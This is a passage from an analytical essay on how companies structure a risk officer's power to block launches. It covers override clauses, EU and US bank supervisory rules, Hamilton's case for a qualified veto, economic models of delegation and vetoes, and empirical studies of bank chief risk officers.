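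The rate at which objections are overruled can also fall without any improvement. MF Global's board raised the limit over Roseman's concerns in September and November 2010. When it raised the limit again in March 2011, Stockman supported the increase, so the board overruled nobody. At Credit Suisse, the most senior executives overruled no objections to Archegos because none reached them.

These cases also can't show how often overruling an objection is a mistake. Investigators interviewed more than 80 people about Archegos because the bank had lost billions, and an overruled objection that leads to no harm doesn't prompt that kind of inquiry. Bard became news because employees talked to reporters. NASA launched the space shuttle Discovery in 2006 over the objections of its safety chief and chief engineer, and it returned safely. The cases are good evidence of how objections fail, but a selection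 of only successful launches would be just as one-sided and would make risk officers look too cautious.

To interpret its own rate, an organisation needs to know what happened after each launch. In the first example, the officer raised no objection to 80 launches. Suppose 4 of those (5%) caused serious problems. If 6 of the 18 launches that went ahead over an objection (33%) also caused serious problems, the officer was picking out dangerous launches and the executives were ignoring useful advice. If only one did, the objections were hardly better than chance. Serious harm is rare in practice, so the organisation would have to count smaller problems, such as complaints and near misses, over several years. It would also have to record any safeguards that managers added because of an objection, since a warning that made a product safer could otherwise look unfounded.

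The reasons executives give at the time also help show whether they are considering the objections. If they cite the deadline or a competitor every time, they probably aren't. MF Global's directors at least gave a testable reason when they said the lenders would not all demand cash at once.

Self-censorship is harder to detect because it leaves no formal objection to count. An auditor would need the drafts of each review and the messages between analysts. If a first draft contains ten serious doubts and the final review contains two, the auditor can ask who removed the other eight and why. The Archegos investigators could see how worried an analyst was because they had his messages to his supervisor. An organisation can also ask an outside reviewer to reassess a sample of launches that nobody opposed, without telling the reviewer how they turned out.

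A log of objections should also record changes to limits and tests, and who requested each one. Credit Suisse raised two limits and made a test less strict for Archegos, and a count of overruled objections would have included none of these changes.

Such records can change how officers behave. An officer who expects an auditor to read the file after an accident may object to nearly everything as a precaution. The overruling rate would rise even if executives judged launches as they had before.

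## Override clauses and the power to dismiss

An override clause specifies who may lift a block, on what grounds, and what record must be kept. Suppose a company's policy reads "the risk officer may block a launch, subject to override by management". A divisional manager could lift a block by email without giving a reason, and the board might hear of it a month later. Nobody could say whether the manager had broken the policy, because it does not specify which managers may override a block, on what grounds, or what they must record.

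### What the clause has to settle

The power to override usually goes to the chief executive, a committee of the board or the full board. A chief executive can decide within an hour and knows the product, but often wants the launch. A committee of outside directors has less at stake in the launch date and can meet by phone within a day or two. The full board has the most authority, but it is slow to gather, and the chief executive may chair it.

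The clause should also limit the grounds for an override, and "in the interests of the company" is too broad to do that. A tighter clause might allow an override only if the officer has a fact wrong, if new safeguards answer the objection, or if waiting would hurt people, as when hospitals need a replacement for a faulty pump. A rival's launch date would not be enough. But whoever overrides the officer also judges whether the grounds apply, so narrow grounds do little unless somebody else reads the reasons.

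Those reasons should be written down before the launch and should answer the officer's objection. Suppose an officer blocks a medical chatbot because it recommended dangerous doses in 3 of 200 tests. An adequate reason would be that engineers have removed dosage advice and the chatbot gave none in 500 new tests, which an auditor can check. "We are comfortable with the remaining risk" would be inadequate because it doesn't address the dangerous doses.

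A chief executive who knows that the outside directors will read the reasons for an override the same day has more cause to think carefully than one whose reasons go into a file. German banks get some of this effect by highlighting in the risk report any loan that a managing director makes against the votes.

The clause also has to specify whether the launch waits after someone signs the override. A gap of 48 hours would give directors time to step in, but it would also delay justified launches by two days.

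### The chief executive or the board

If the chief executive can override a risk officer's veto, the veto is only advice on the chief executive's own launches, but it can still stop a launch proposed by someone else.

Suppose a risk officer blocks ten of a company's 100 launches in a year, and eight of the ten belong to product managers whose work the chief executive barely knows. If the officer had only an escalation-only right, those managers could launch before the officer got to see the chief executive. With the veto, they need the chief executive's signature to launch. Some will fix the product instead of asking for it, so in these eight cases the officer has much more than an advisory role.

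The chief executive has personally promised the other two products to investors. Overriding the officer on these launches takes one signature from someone who made up their mind months ago, and the officer gets a written record and perhaps a few hours' pause. The claim is therefore wrong about ordinary launches but close to right about the ones the chief executive has championed, which probably include the largest.

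Warnings about Archegos never reached the top of Credit Suisse. Even the weaker arrangement, a block that only the chief executive could lift, would have forced someone to tell him about the client. But the risk staff would have had to use the block, and they had approved every payment Archegos asked for.

If only the board can override a block, the chief executive has to persuade people who didn't propose the launch, ideally with the risk officer in the room. That is a real change, but directors get most of their information from the chief executive, and MF Global's directors heard from their risk officer and still raised the limit. Directors also can't sensibly rule on ten blocks a year over minor changes to an app. A company could let chief executives lift blocks on easily reversed launches if they notify the board, and leave all other blocks to outside directors.

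### Hamilton's argument for a veto that can fail

The best-known defence of an overridable veto is Alexander Hamilton's *Federalist* No. 73 (1788), an essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. The Constitution lets the president return a bill to Congress with objections, but the bill still becomes law if two-thirds of each house vote for it again. Hamilton called this a qualified negative, as opposed to an absolute one, which nobody could reverse.

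Hamilton argued that a qualified veto, which the legislature could override, might prove more effective than an absolute one because it would give less offence and presidents would therefore use it more often. The British king hesitated to use his absolute veto against both houses of Parliament, and Hamilton expected a president elected for four years to be more timid still. A president who feared to kill a law alone might be willing to send it back for another look. If the objection then prevailed, a good part of the legislature would have taken the president's side and would share the responsibility. Hamilton also thought a flat refusal "more harsh, and more apt to irritate" than an argument that others could accept or reject. He cited New York, where a council of the governor and senior judges had used a qualified veto freely and often successfully.

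Later history mostly fits the idea that a veto is used more readily when it can be overridden. No British monarch has refused a bill since 1708, whereas American presidents have vetoed more than 2,500, and Congress has overridden little more than a hundred of those vetoes. But roughly a thousand were pocket vetoes, which a president makes by leaving a bill unsigned after Congress has adjourned, and which Congress can't override. Presidents have used those freely too, so their independence and their standing with voters may explain their willingness to veto better than the possibility of an override does.

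Hamilton's reasoning about psychology applies fairly well to risk officers. An officer who stops a launch alone will take the blame if the product would have been fine, and must keep working with colleagues who lost a bonus because of the decision. Sending the launch to the board for a second decision is easier, but it may be too easy, since an officer can block every difficult launch just to make the board responsible.

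His conclusion holds only if the company lets enough of the officer's blocks stand. Suppose ten launches in a year are dangerous, and the officer would dare to block two of them with a binding veto but eight with an overridable one. If the company overrides five of the eight blocks, three dangerous launches stay blocked, one more than under the binding veto. If it overrides seven, only one stays blocked. In this example, the overridable veto stops more dangerous launches only if the company overrides fewer than six of the eight blocks.

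How often a company overrides a veto depends on how hard it is to do so. A bill that passes the Senate by 60 votes to 40 falls short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so its sponsors have to win over senators who voted against it. A chief executive who approved a launch and can override the veto alone doesn't have to win over anyone. A company that wants the benefit Hamilton described therefore has to require wider agreement for the override than for the launch.

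### What European bank supervisors say about a risk veto

Supervisors in the European Union have accepted the idea of a veto for risk officers since at least 2010, without ever requiring one. That year the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), a body of national regulators, wrote in its *High level principles for risk management* that a chief risk officer should be independent and senior enough "to challenge (and potentially veto)" the bank's decision-making. CEBS did not specify which decisions the veto might cover or who could reverse it. It also placed the risk function at arm's length from decision-making, which is hard to reconcile with a power to stop decisions.

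Some respondents to the draft wanted the reference to a veto removed. They argued that it could mislead, and that the officer's challenges should carry enough authority that even a chief executive would hesitate to override them (CEBS, 2010). CEBS kept the reference because a potential veto would strengthen the officer's position. The critics described a healthy bank, but rules cannot make a chief executive hesitate, and a formal veto matters most when the chief executive is willing to override the officer.

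The European Banking Authority (EBA) took over from CEBS in 2011, and its guidelines now cover the same topics in more detail. In August 2026, EBA's web page for its *Guidelines on internal governance under CRD* (the Capital Requirements Directive, the EU law behind the guidelines) still listed the 2021 version as in force. EBA (2025) consulted on a revision from August to November 2025, mainly because the directive had changed. Its *Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2025) left the provisions on vetoes unchanged.

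Under those provisions, a bank may choose whether to give its head of risk a veto over decisions made below the management body (the EBA's term for a bank's top decision-makers), such as a credit decision, an investment decision or the setting of a limit. A bank that grants a veto should specify its scope, the procedure for escalation or appeal, and how the management body will be involved. With or without a veto, the bank should have a strengthened process for approving anything on which the head of risk has expressed a negative view.

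This is a sensible outline of an override clause, but several parts are missing. The head of risk should document the grounds for an objection, but the veto paragraph doesn't require the people who override it to do the same. It also sets no permissible grounds for an override and no waiting period. The veto applies only below the management body, so if a product is important enough for that body to approve, the head of risk can challenge the decision but can't block it.

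The term "management body" leaves another gap because it covers both the executives who run a bank and the directors who supervise them. Elsewhere the EBA adds "in its supervisory function" when it means the directors, but it doesn't in the veto paragraph. A bank could apparently send the appeal to its chief executive and the other executives, which would be the weaker of the two arrangements compared above.

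Under the guidelines, the risk and compliance functions should take part in approving new products, and a bank should not begin a new activity until it has the resources to understand and manage the risks. An officer who can show that nobody at the bank knows how to value a new derivative therefore has a specific reason for delay, which is harder to ignore than general unease.

### Dismissal, pay and budget

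Hamilton's essay on the veto opens with the president's salary. He argued that if Congress could raise or cut it at will, the president would be independent only in name, because "a power over a man's support is a power over his will". The Constitution therefore fixes the salary for each term. Congress also cannot dismiss a president merely for vetoing a bill.

Most risk officers have no such security. A chief executive who can't override a block but can dismiss the officer may quickly appoint a successor who will approve the launch. Dismissal is at least conspicuous. A hint about next year's bonus isn't, and it can keep the officer from blocking the launch in the first place. A chief executive can also move the officer's reporting line without attracting much notice, as happened at MF Global.

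The EBA's draft is firmer on removal than on overrides. The heads of risk, compliance and internal audit "must not" be removed without the prior approval of the management body in its supervisory function, a rule the draft takes from the directive. If a significant bank removes one of them, it should promptly give its supervisor the main reasons. The supervising directors should also directly oversee these officers' pay. Control staff's pay should not depend on the results of the activities they check.

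In the United States, the OCC's heightened standards for large banks similarly protect the "chief risk executive," who ranks one level below the chief executive. The board or its risk committee approves this person's appointment, removal and annual pay. The chief risk executive has unrestricted access to the board and its committees, and no executive from a revenue-earning unit may oversee the risk staff.

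Under the standards, risk staff should also tell the chief executive and the board or its risk committee if their assessment differs significantly from a business unit's. If it differs from the chief executive's, they should tell the board or the committee. They should do the same if the chief executive ignores the bank's risk framework or fails to hold business units to it. This amounts to a well-protected escalation-only right.

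Few banks will keep these obligations if the OCC raises the asset threshold. KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026) still described that change as a proposal in January 2026. The OCC can extend the standards to a smaller bank if it considers the bank's operations highly complex. Other exempt banks could keep the board's say over dismissal or return it to the chief executive.

Requiring board approval for a dismissal has limits. Directors seldom want to force a chief executive to work with someone the chief executive no longer trusts, and an officer who sees this may resign before the matter reaches the board. Still, the chief executive must explain a dismissal to people who may know that the officer recently blocked a launch. The requirement also lets the company remove an officer who is incompetent or blocks launches out of spite, which guaranteed tenure would make difficult.

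Budget is the easiest of these levers to overlook. Suppose a risk officer has five analysts who review 100 launches a year, or 20 each. If the company cuts the team to two, each analyst has to review 50, about one a week. The officer keeps the same formal veto but now has to block launches on thin evidence or let them pass. A strict override clause can make this worse, since a poorly researched objection is easy to answer. CEBS recognised the problem in 2010, when it told banks to give the risk function enough qualified people, data systems and access to information to do its job. But neither the CEBS principles nor the EBA's draft gives the head of risk a right to refuse a budget cut.

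### A specimen clause

The clause below creates an overridable veto for a company whose launches are hard to reverse. It assumes a board risk committee of five outside directors.

1. *"The risk officer may block any launch of a kind listed in Schedule A by sending written reasons to the launch manager and the board secretary."* The schedule settles the scope. The board should control it, so that a product team can't escape review by relabelling its launch. Sending the reasons to the secretary prevents anyone from shortening them on the way to the directors.

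2. *"The launch shall not begin while the block stands."* This line makes the right a veto instead of a suspensive hold.

3. *"Only the risk committee may lift the block, by the votes of at least four of its five members, after hearing the risk officer in person."* The chief executive can argue for the launch but can't sign it through. Requiring four votes follows Hamilton's model, in which an override takes wider agreement than the original decision.

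4. *"The committee may lift the block only if it finds that the objection rests on an error, that new safeguards answer it, or that delay would cause greater harm to people outside the company."* Lost revenue and a competitor's schedule don't qualify. Directors could still stretch these grounds, which is why the next line makes them explain themselves.

5. *"The committee shall send its written reasons, with any reply from the risk officer, to every director and to the head of internal audit."* The officer's reply shows readers whether the committee answered the actual objection. A company with a safety regulator could add the regulator to the list.

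6. *"The launch shall not begin until 72 hours after the committee has sent its reasons."* This gives the other directors time to call a meeting of the full board. A company could shorten the wait for a product that it can withdraw within minutes, or waive it where the committee has found that delay would do greater harm.

7. *"Nobody may remove the risk officer, or reduce the officer's pay, budget or staff, or change the officer's reporting line, without the risk committee's prior approval."* The line covers the cheaper ways of getting round a veto as well as dismissal. It doesn't stop managers from giving the officer more work with the same staff, so the committee would need to compare the two each year.

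8. *"A block remains in force if the risk officer leaves, and a successor may withdraw it only with the risk committee's consent."* Dismissing the officer therefore doesn't release the product. The officer gains no job security by blocking a launch either, because the block no longer depends on who holds the post.

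## How each design trades wrong approvals against wrong blocks

A risk officer who can stop launches will prevent some wrong approvals (dangerous launches that go ahead) but will also cause some wrong blocks (safe launches that are stopped). A company could avoid all wrong approvals by launching nothing, or all wrong blocks by launching everything, so the choice between an escalation-only right and a veto depends on how often each design leads to each mistake and how much harm each mistake does.

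Economists have studied this choice with mathematical models since the 1980s. Most of the models describe firms in general, and each leaves out something that matters in a launch decision.

### Two approvals instead of one

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) starts from the observation that everyone who judges projects makes errors. It compares two ways of combining two reviewers. In what it calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, because a project that one reviewer rejects gets a second chance with the other.

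If two reviewers judge independently and each approves a project with probability *p*, both approve it with probability *p*², and at least one does with probability *p*(2 − *p*). Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of safe projects and 40% of dangerous ones. If both must approve, the company launches 81% of the safe projects and 16% of the dangerous ones. If either can approve, it launches 99% of the safe projects and 64% of the dangerous ones. Requiring a second approval reduces wrong approvals and adds wrong blocks, as long as the second reviewer sometimes refuses both safe and dangerous projects.

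The two systems reach different decisions only when the reviewers disagree about a project. Sah and Stiglitz therefore compare them by asking whether projects with mixed reviews would make or lose money on average. A risk officer's binding veto raises a narrower version of this question, because it changes the outcome only when the executive approves a proposal and the officer opposes it.

They also show that requiring both reviewers to approve gives the same results as letting either one veto, if passing messages takes no time or effort. In a real company it takes some of both, so the results can differ. If the officer is ill on launch day, a product that needs the officer's signature is delayed, but one that needs only the absence of an objection can still launch.

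### A hundred proposals

In an invented example, a company considers 100 proposals a year, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are safe. An executive deciding alone approves 4 of the dangerous ones and 81 of the safe ones. A risk officer examines the proposals independently and objects to 70% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones.

With a binding veto, the officer blocks an average, over many years, of 2.8 of the 4 dangerous proposals that the executive approved (70%) and 16.2 of the 81 safe ones (20%). The veto produces a net gain if a dangerous launch costs more than about 5.8 times what a safe launch earns (16.2 ÷ 2.8).

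With an escalation-only right, the executive hears those 19 objections and decides again. If the executive heeds 80% of the objections to dangerous products and 30% of the objections to safe ones, the company stops 2.24 dangerous launches and 4.86 safe ones. A binding veto would stop only 0.56 more dangerous launches, but also 11.34 more safe ones. The veto is better only if a dangerous launch costs more than 20.25 times what a safe one earns.

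If a safe launch earns $1 million and a dangerous one costs $10 million, an escalation-only right saves the company $17.5 million a year and a veto saves $11.8 million. If a dangerous launch costs $30 million, the veto saves more, $67.8 million compared with $62.3 million. But these sums depend on whose losses the company counts. If a dangerous launch costs the company $10 million and its customers another $40 million, an escalation-only right is better for the company alone, but a veto is better for the company and its customers combined.

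Some designs fall between these two. The table also includes a case in which half the objections reach the executive after the launch, and another in which only a committee of outside directors can override the officer. The committee upholds 90% of objections to dangerous products and 50% of objections to safe ones.

| Design | Dangerous launches a year | Safe launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| Executive decides alone | 4 | 81 |
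| Escalation-only right, half the objections too late | 2.88 | 78.57 |
| Escalation-only right, all objections in time | 1.76 | 76.14 |
| Veto that the outside directors can override | 1.48 | 72.9 |
| Binding veto | 1.2 | 64.8 |

A suspensive hold ensures that every objection is heard in time, so it moves the company from the second row to the third without giving the officer the final decision. A binding veto is harder to justify when the directors' committee is available. It beats the committee only if a dangerous launch costs at least about 29 times what a safe one earns.

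This comparison depends on the executive's ability to tell a good objection from a bad one. If the executive overrules objections by habit and heeds 30% of them regardless of merit, the escalation-only right stops 0.84 dangerous launches and 4.86 safe ones, the same ratio as under the veto. A binding veto is then better than escalation whenever the officer's objections are worth having at all, which is when a dangerous launch does more than 5.8 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The threshold is 20.25 when the executive can tell good objections from bad.

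The share of dangerous proposals matters as much. If only 2 of the 100 are dangerous, and the executive and the officer are as accurate as before, a veto stops 0.56 dangerous launches and 17.64 safe ones. The veto would then pay off only if a dangerous launch cost more than 31.5 times what a safe one earns. Losses from a rocket or a hard-to-recall AI model might easily exceed that ratio, but losses from a small loan programme that the bank can close after six months probably wouldn't.

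More vetoes bring diminishing returns. In the original example, a second independent and equally accurate officer would stop 0.84 of the 1.2 remaining dangerous launches and 12.96 of the 64.8 remaining safe ones, or more than 15 safe launches for each dangerous one. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how many reviewers an organisation should have when it counts both kinds of error and the cost of each review.

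### When both people read the same evidence

The calculation assumes, as Sah and Stiglitz do, that the reviewers err independently. But when two people read the same test report, their errors are often correlated. If the tests missed a fault, the executive and the officer will probably both approve the product.

The officer's objections may overlap with the executive's own refusals. At the largest possible overlap, the officer still objects to 7 of the 10 dangerous proposals and 18 of the 90 safe ones, but these include all 6 dangerous and 9 safe proposals that the executive has already rejected. The veto then stops only 1 more dangerous launch and 9 more safe ones. It blocks fewer safe products than before, but it is justified only if a dangerous launch costs at least 9 times what a safe one earns, up from 5.8 times.

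A company can therefore make a veto more useful, without changing its wording, by giving the officer separate tests and sources. This would also help somewhat under an escalation-only right, because an executive learns more from an objection based on new data than from a second opinion on old data.

### Reviewers who count on each other

So far the executive's standards have stayed fixed. Sah and Stiglitz also let reviewers choose how strict to be, and found that each reviewer in a hierarchy is more lenient than one in a polyarchy, because the first reviewer knows that someone else will check the decision and the second knows that someone already has.

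A veto can lose its benefit if the executive and the officer each become more lenient because they rely on the other. Suppose the executive now approves 8 dangerous proposals and 88 safe ones, and the officer objects to only half of the dangerous ones and a tenth of the safe ones. The company then launches 4 dangerous products, as many as when the executive decided alone, and about 79 safe ones instead of 81.

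In the model, this leniency is sensible because both reviewers want the organisation to earn as much as possible, which means not rejecting good projects. In one worked example, where a bad project loses as much as a good one earns, letting either reviewer approve is more profitable than requiring both to approve, even when most projects are bad. This is because the reviewers tighten their standards, and a good project rejected by one can still be approved by the other. The assumption of equal gains and losses does not hold for a launch that could kill people. An executive with a sales target may also be lenient for a worse reason, since a veto lets the executive push for every launch and leave the officer to say no.

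*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) models a neutral boss and a subordinate who favours acceptance, each with some evidence about a project. In the model, requiring both to vote yes gives worse results than letting the boss decide after hearing the subordinate's recommendation. The subordinate is less careful about voting yes, knowing that the project also needs the boss's vote.

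This result favors advice over vetoes only if the neutral person makes the final decision. Under most escalation-only rights, an executive who wants the launch makes that decision. The result better supports an informed committee of outside directors that hears the executive and the risk officer and then decides.

### Who has a reason to investigate

An officer's accuracy depends partly on effort, and effort depends on whether the findings will affect the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which introduced the distinction between formal and real authority, models this. A boss and a subordinate each spend effort investigating a set of projects, and each learns either everything about them or nothing. If the boss has formal authority and learns the facts, she picks her favourite. If she learns nothing, picking blindly would be worse than accepting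 the subordinate's proposal, so she accepts it and the subordinate has real authority.

The subordinate's research therefore affects the decision only if the boss stays uninformed. If she has a 60% chance of learning the facts, his findings can determine the decision at most 40% of the time. If her chance falls to 20%, that maximum rises to 80%, which doubles the reward for his effort. Giving him formal authority encourages him further, because she can no longer overrule him.

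A risk officer with an escalation-only right resembles the subordinate, with little reason to spend three weeks testing if the executives have already made up their minds. Suppose that a veto makes the testing worthwhile, and that the officer in the example now objects to 85% of dangerous proposals and only 10% of safe ones. The veto then stops 3.4 dangerous launches and 8.1 safe ones. It is better than merely hearing the less diligent officer once a dangerous launch costs about 2.8 times what a safe one earns. With equal diligence the figure was 20.25, so a modest effect on the officer's effort can outweigh the earlier calculation. Hamilton's qualified veto could also change these rates, if an officer who fears less blame objects more often.

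A veto can also reduce effort by executives and product teams. In the model, a boss who gives up the decision also investigates less, so executives might stop thinking about risk once the officer holds a veto. Product teams are subordinates too, and a team that expects the officer to block its work has less reason to develop anything new.

Two of the model's assumptions don't fit launches. Aghion and Tirole mostly assume that the subordinate's favourite project leaves the boss no worse off than doing nothing, so if she accepts it unread, she misses out on a better project at most. But an executive who accepts a launch unread may cause a disaster. The model's subordinate also both investigates and proposes, whereas a company splits those jobs between the risk officer and the product manager. If a busy executive approves whatever arrives, the product manager gains real authority rather than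 the officer.

Urgency increases the product manager's advantage. The shorter a product's commercial life, the less time the boss in the model spends checking it before she gives in. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate whose project the boss would dislike might gain by proposing it late, although this could make her suspicious. They also observe that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. A risk officer who first sees a product a week before its launch is in a similar position, with or without a veto.

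Executives can keep the final decision and still encourage subordinates' effort if they earn a reputation for overruling them only on important matters. Earning that reputation takes a long series of decisions and some patience. It is least reliable for the most valuable launch, because every executive will consider that launch important.

### What people report and what they never propose

A reviewer needs information that often only the product team has. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can make his boss's research easier by telling her what he already knows, but he does so only if he would gain more from her being informed than from keeping real authority. If her favourite project would give him 30% of the benefit of his own favourite, and he has a 60% chance of learning enough to propose his own, he keeps quiet. When the two have little agreement about projects, the subordinate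 shares more if he has the right to make the decision.

By the same logic, a product team may tell an adviser about a worrying test result but hide it from an officer who could use it to block the launch. The model assumes that nobody can enforce sharing. A company can partly enforce it by giving the officer direct access to test data and punishing people who conceal results, but it can't easily make an engineer mention a hunch.

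Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a boss should usually let a better-informed subordinate decide instead of asking for advice, unless their aims differ too much compared with how uncertain she is. Suppose the right size for a loan is between zero and €10 million, and only the loan manager knows the amount, but he always wants to lend €1 million too much. If the bank lets him decide, it lends €1 million too much every time. If the bank decides, he has a reason to exaggerate, so his advice becomes vague. Suppose the bank can learn from him only whether the right amount is above or below €5 million. If it then lends €7.5 million or €2.5 million, it is wrong by €1.25 million on average.

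Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the boss worse off than handing over the decision, unless the conflict is extreme. A loan manager who fears a refusal will propose what the bank is likely to accept instead of what he knows to be right. This is the most direct theoretical argument against vetoes, but it carries over poorly to launches. The loan manager chooses a point on a scale and misses by a little, while a launch decision is often yes or no. Garfagnini and colleagues found no such advantage in handing over yes-or-no decisions. If the boss has no evidence of her own and the subordinate's bias is small, she gets the same result by asking for advice. The conflict over a launch can also be extreme, as when a team's jobs depend on a product that might injure customers.

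A veto can also deter poor projects without being used. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, found that a veto beats delegation if it leads the subordinate to drop poor projects he would otherwise have carried out and such projects are common enough. This holds however far apart the two sides' aims are.

In the example of 100 proposals, if the prospect of a veto makes product teams abandon 5 of the 10 dangerous proposals before submitting them, only 0.6 dangerous products reach the market instead of 4. The veto then prevents 3.4 dangerous launches instead of 2.8 and is worthwhile above a ratio of about 4.8. If the teams also abandon 10 safe proposals that looked hard to defend, the company loses 23.4 safe launches in all, and that threshold rises to 6.9. The subordinate in Marino's model knows which projects are poor, but a team that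 sincerely believes in a dangerous product won't withdraw it.

The effect of a veto also depends on the default, meaning the decision that takes effect after the veto. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) showed that a boss who chooses the right default can achieve through a veto anything that a workable set of incentives could achieve without payments. The usual default for a launch is that nothing goes out. A company could instead let a blocked app go to 500 volunteers under supervision, though a rocket has no such middle course. With such a trial as the default, the officer might block more readily, since a wrong block would do less harm, and the trial would produce evidence for the next decision.

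### When an independent risk manager gives in

*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005 working paper, final version 2009) shows how disagreement can help, whereas in the models so far it is mainly a nuisance. A manager with private information chooses a project, and an employee with different preferences has to carry it out. The project succeeds only if the manager has chosen well and the employee works hard. A manager who expects resistance to a pet project has more reason to follow the evidence. The employee then has more reason to trust the manager's choice but less enthusiasm for the work, so some disagreement is best and too much is harmful.

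In companion research, the same economists found that companies performed better when more of their top executives had arrived before the chief executive. They acknowledge that this could have other explanations.

The employee in the model has no veto, but he has power because he is needed. Engineers who must prepare a launch have the same power. A risk officer usually doesn't, because a product can launch even if the officer is unenthusiastic. Such an officer needs another source of leverage, and a required signature is the obvious one.

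But a required signature can also fail. In *Financial Risk Management* (2009), Landier, Sraer and Thesmar model a trader who picks one of two assets and needs a risk manager's approval to buy it. Both see the same imperfect evidence about which asset will pay off. The trader earns more if the riskier asset succeeds and loses nothing if it fails.

Suppose the evidence favours the safer asset and is right 70% of the time. The risk manager would approve the safer asset in 80% of cases and the riskier one in 40%. If the trader's bonus for success with the safer asset is $10,000, the expected bonus from choosing it is 0.7 × 0.8 × $10,000, or $5,600. If the bonus for the riskier asset is $30,000, the expected bonus is 0.3 × 0.4 × $30,000, or $3,600, so the trader picks the safer one. If the riskier asset's bonus rises to $50,000 while the risk manager's powers and judgement stay the same, its expected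 bonus becomes $6,000, and the trader picks it despite the lower chance of approval.

Landier and colleagues found that the arrangement also weakens if the risk manager shares in the gains, if the risky asset becomes riskier, or if the evidence is less reliable. A trader can also win approval with favours, such as the promise of a better-paid job on the trading floor, and the more the trader stands to gain, the more readily the trader can offer them. Société Générale's inquiry into its $7.7 billion trading loss of January 2008 reported collusion by an employee in the office that processed the trader's deals. The proposed remedy is to charge the risk manager more for capital when an investment goes against the evidence, which gives the manager a stronger reason to refuse. This remedy works poorly if the evidence is weak or if market prices understate the danger.

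A trader whose first choice is vetoed can switch to another asset within minutes. A product team that has spent two years on one product has no alternative to offer on launch day, so a veto then comes too late to influence what the team builds. The prospect of a veto could have influenced that choice two years earlier if the team had known what the officer would refuse.

All of these models also describe a single organisation, whereas Bouvard and Lee (2016), in *Risk Management Failures*, consider financial firms racing for the same trades. Time pressure makes careful checking more expensive, and each firm that stops checking adds to the pressure on the others. Every firm can then have good reason to abandon risk management, although all would be better off keeping it. In the example of 100 proposals, a race raises what a safe launch earns, because a delayed product may lose its market to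 a rival. If a safe launch earns $1 million and a dangerous one costs $30 million, a binding veto beats an escalation-only right. If competition raises the earnings to $2 million, the ratio of the loss to the earnings falls from 30 to 15 and the company does better with an escalation-only right, although the product is no less dangerous.

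## What bank studies show about risk officers' power

Banks are the best place to look for data on how many good and bad decisions a risk officer's veto stops, because they make thousands of similar loans and record which ones go bad.

Most of the research doesn't measure whether risk officers have vetoes. One bank may have a risk officer whom nobody consults. Another may pay its risk officer more than most of its executives but not let the officer refuse a loan. At a third, a junior risk manager on a fixed salary may turn loans down every day. Only the third bank's risk manager has the power to refuse, so we can learn little about that power from a study that finds good results at the second bank.

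### Having a risk officer

The best-known study of risk officers covers 72 listed American companies that own banks, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used the companies' public filings to give each one a yearly score, the risk management index, for 1994 to 2009. The score combines six facts:

- whether the company has a chief risk officer (CRO) or an equivalent
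- whether the CRO is an executive officer
- whether the CRO is among the five highest-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay, without shares and options, compares with the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies that year

None of the six components of the score measures whether a CRO has the right to refuse anything, so a CRO with a binding veto and one with an escalation-only right would get the same score if their pay, rank and committees were the same.

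The index is also of little use for measuring the effect of simply having a CRO, because hardly any bank entered the financial crisis without one. The share of companies with a CRO rose from 40% in 1994 to 96% in 2006 and 100% by 2008. The definition is also broad enough to include a chief lending officer with a company-wide remit, who may be someone a risk officer ought to restrain.

A new risk officer could even lead a bank to take more risk. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, points out that some banks may gain confidence from the extra oversight and decide they had been too cautious. That decision could be sensible, so a bank's total risk is a poor measure of how good its risk officer is.

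### The officer's standing

Since nearly all the companies had a CRO by 2006, differences in their scores before the crisis came mainly from the officer's rank and pay and the board's risk committee. In 2007 and 2008, companies with higher scores had a smaller share of bad loans, higher profits, better share returns and lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli define as the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. A score one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly strong one, was associated with about 11% lower tail risk.

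The pattern also holds over the longer period from 1995 to 2010. Shares in the average company fell 4.7% on its worst days. A score one standard deviation higher the year before was associated with a fall of about 4.4% when Ellul and Yerramilli compared different companies, and about 4.1% when they compared each company with itself in other years. These differences are modest and appear only after adjusting for size, profitability and other characteristics. The simple correlation between the score and the next year's tail risk is close to zero.

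In the 2010 version of their paper, Ellul and Yerramilli associated the same improvement in the score with a larger fall in tail risk, of 0.62 standard deviations. The later estimate works out at about 0.19, although the two versions cover different years and define tail risk differently. They also reported in 2010 that companies with high scores held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. In the 2012 version, that result was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the very largest companies' disproportionately large holdings of these securities.

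It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the risk officer. When Ellul and Yerramilli replaced the index with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the board's oversight, higher profits during the crisis were linked mainly to the officer's pay. Lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns were linked mainly to an experienced and active risk committee. *Risk governance*, another study of American bank holding companies, likewise found that performance and tail risk were associated with boards' practices for setting risk appetite.

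That comparison may be unfair to the officers, because their pay is hard to observe. Companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the CRO was one of them in only about a fifth of cases. For the other CROs, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay just below that of the fifth-highest earner. A company that paid its CRO almost as much as that earner could therefore look identical to one that paid its CRO half as much.

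A larger problem is that a cautious bank may both avoid risky loans and give its risk officer a senior post. The senior post would then reflect the bank's caution rather than cause it. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this by looking at the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If the companies with the highest tail risk that year had learned from their losses, one would expect them to have strengthened their risk management more than others did. They did not, and their risk management scores were lower afterwards.

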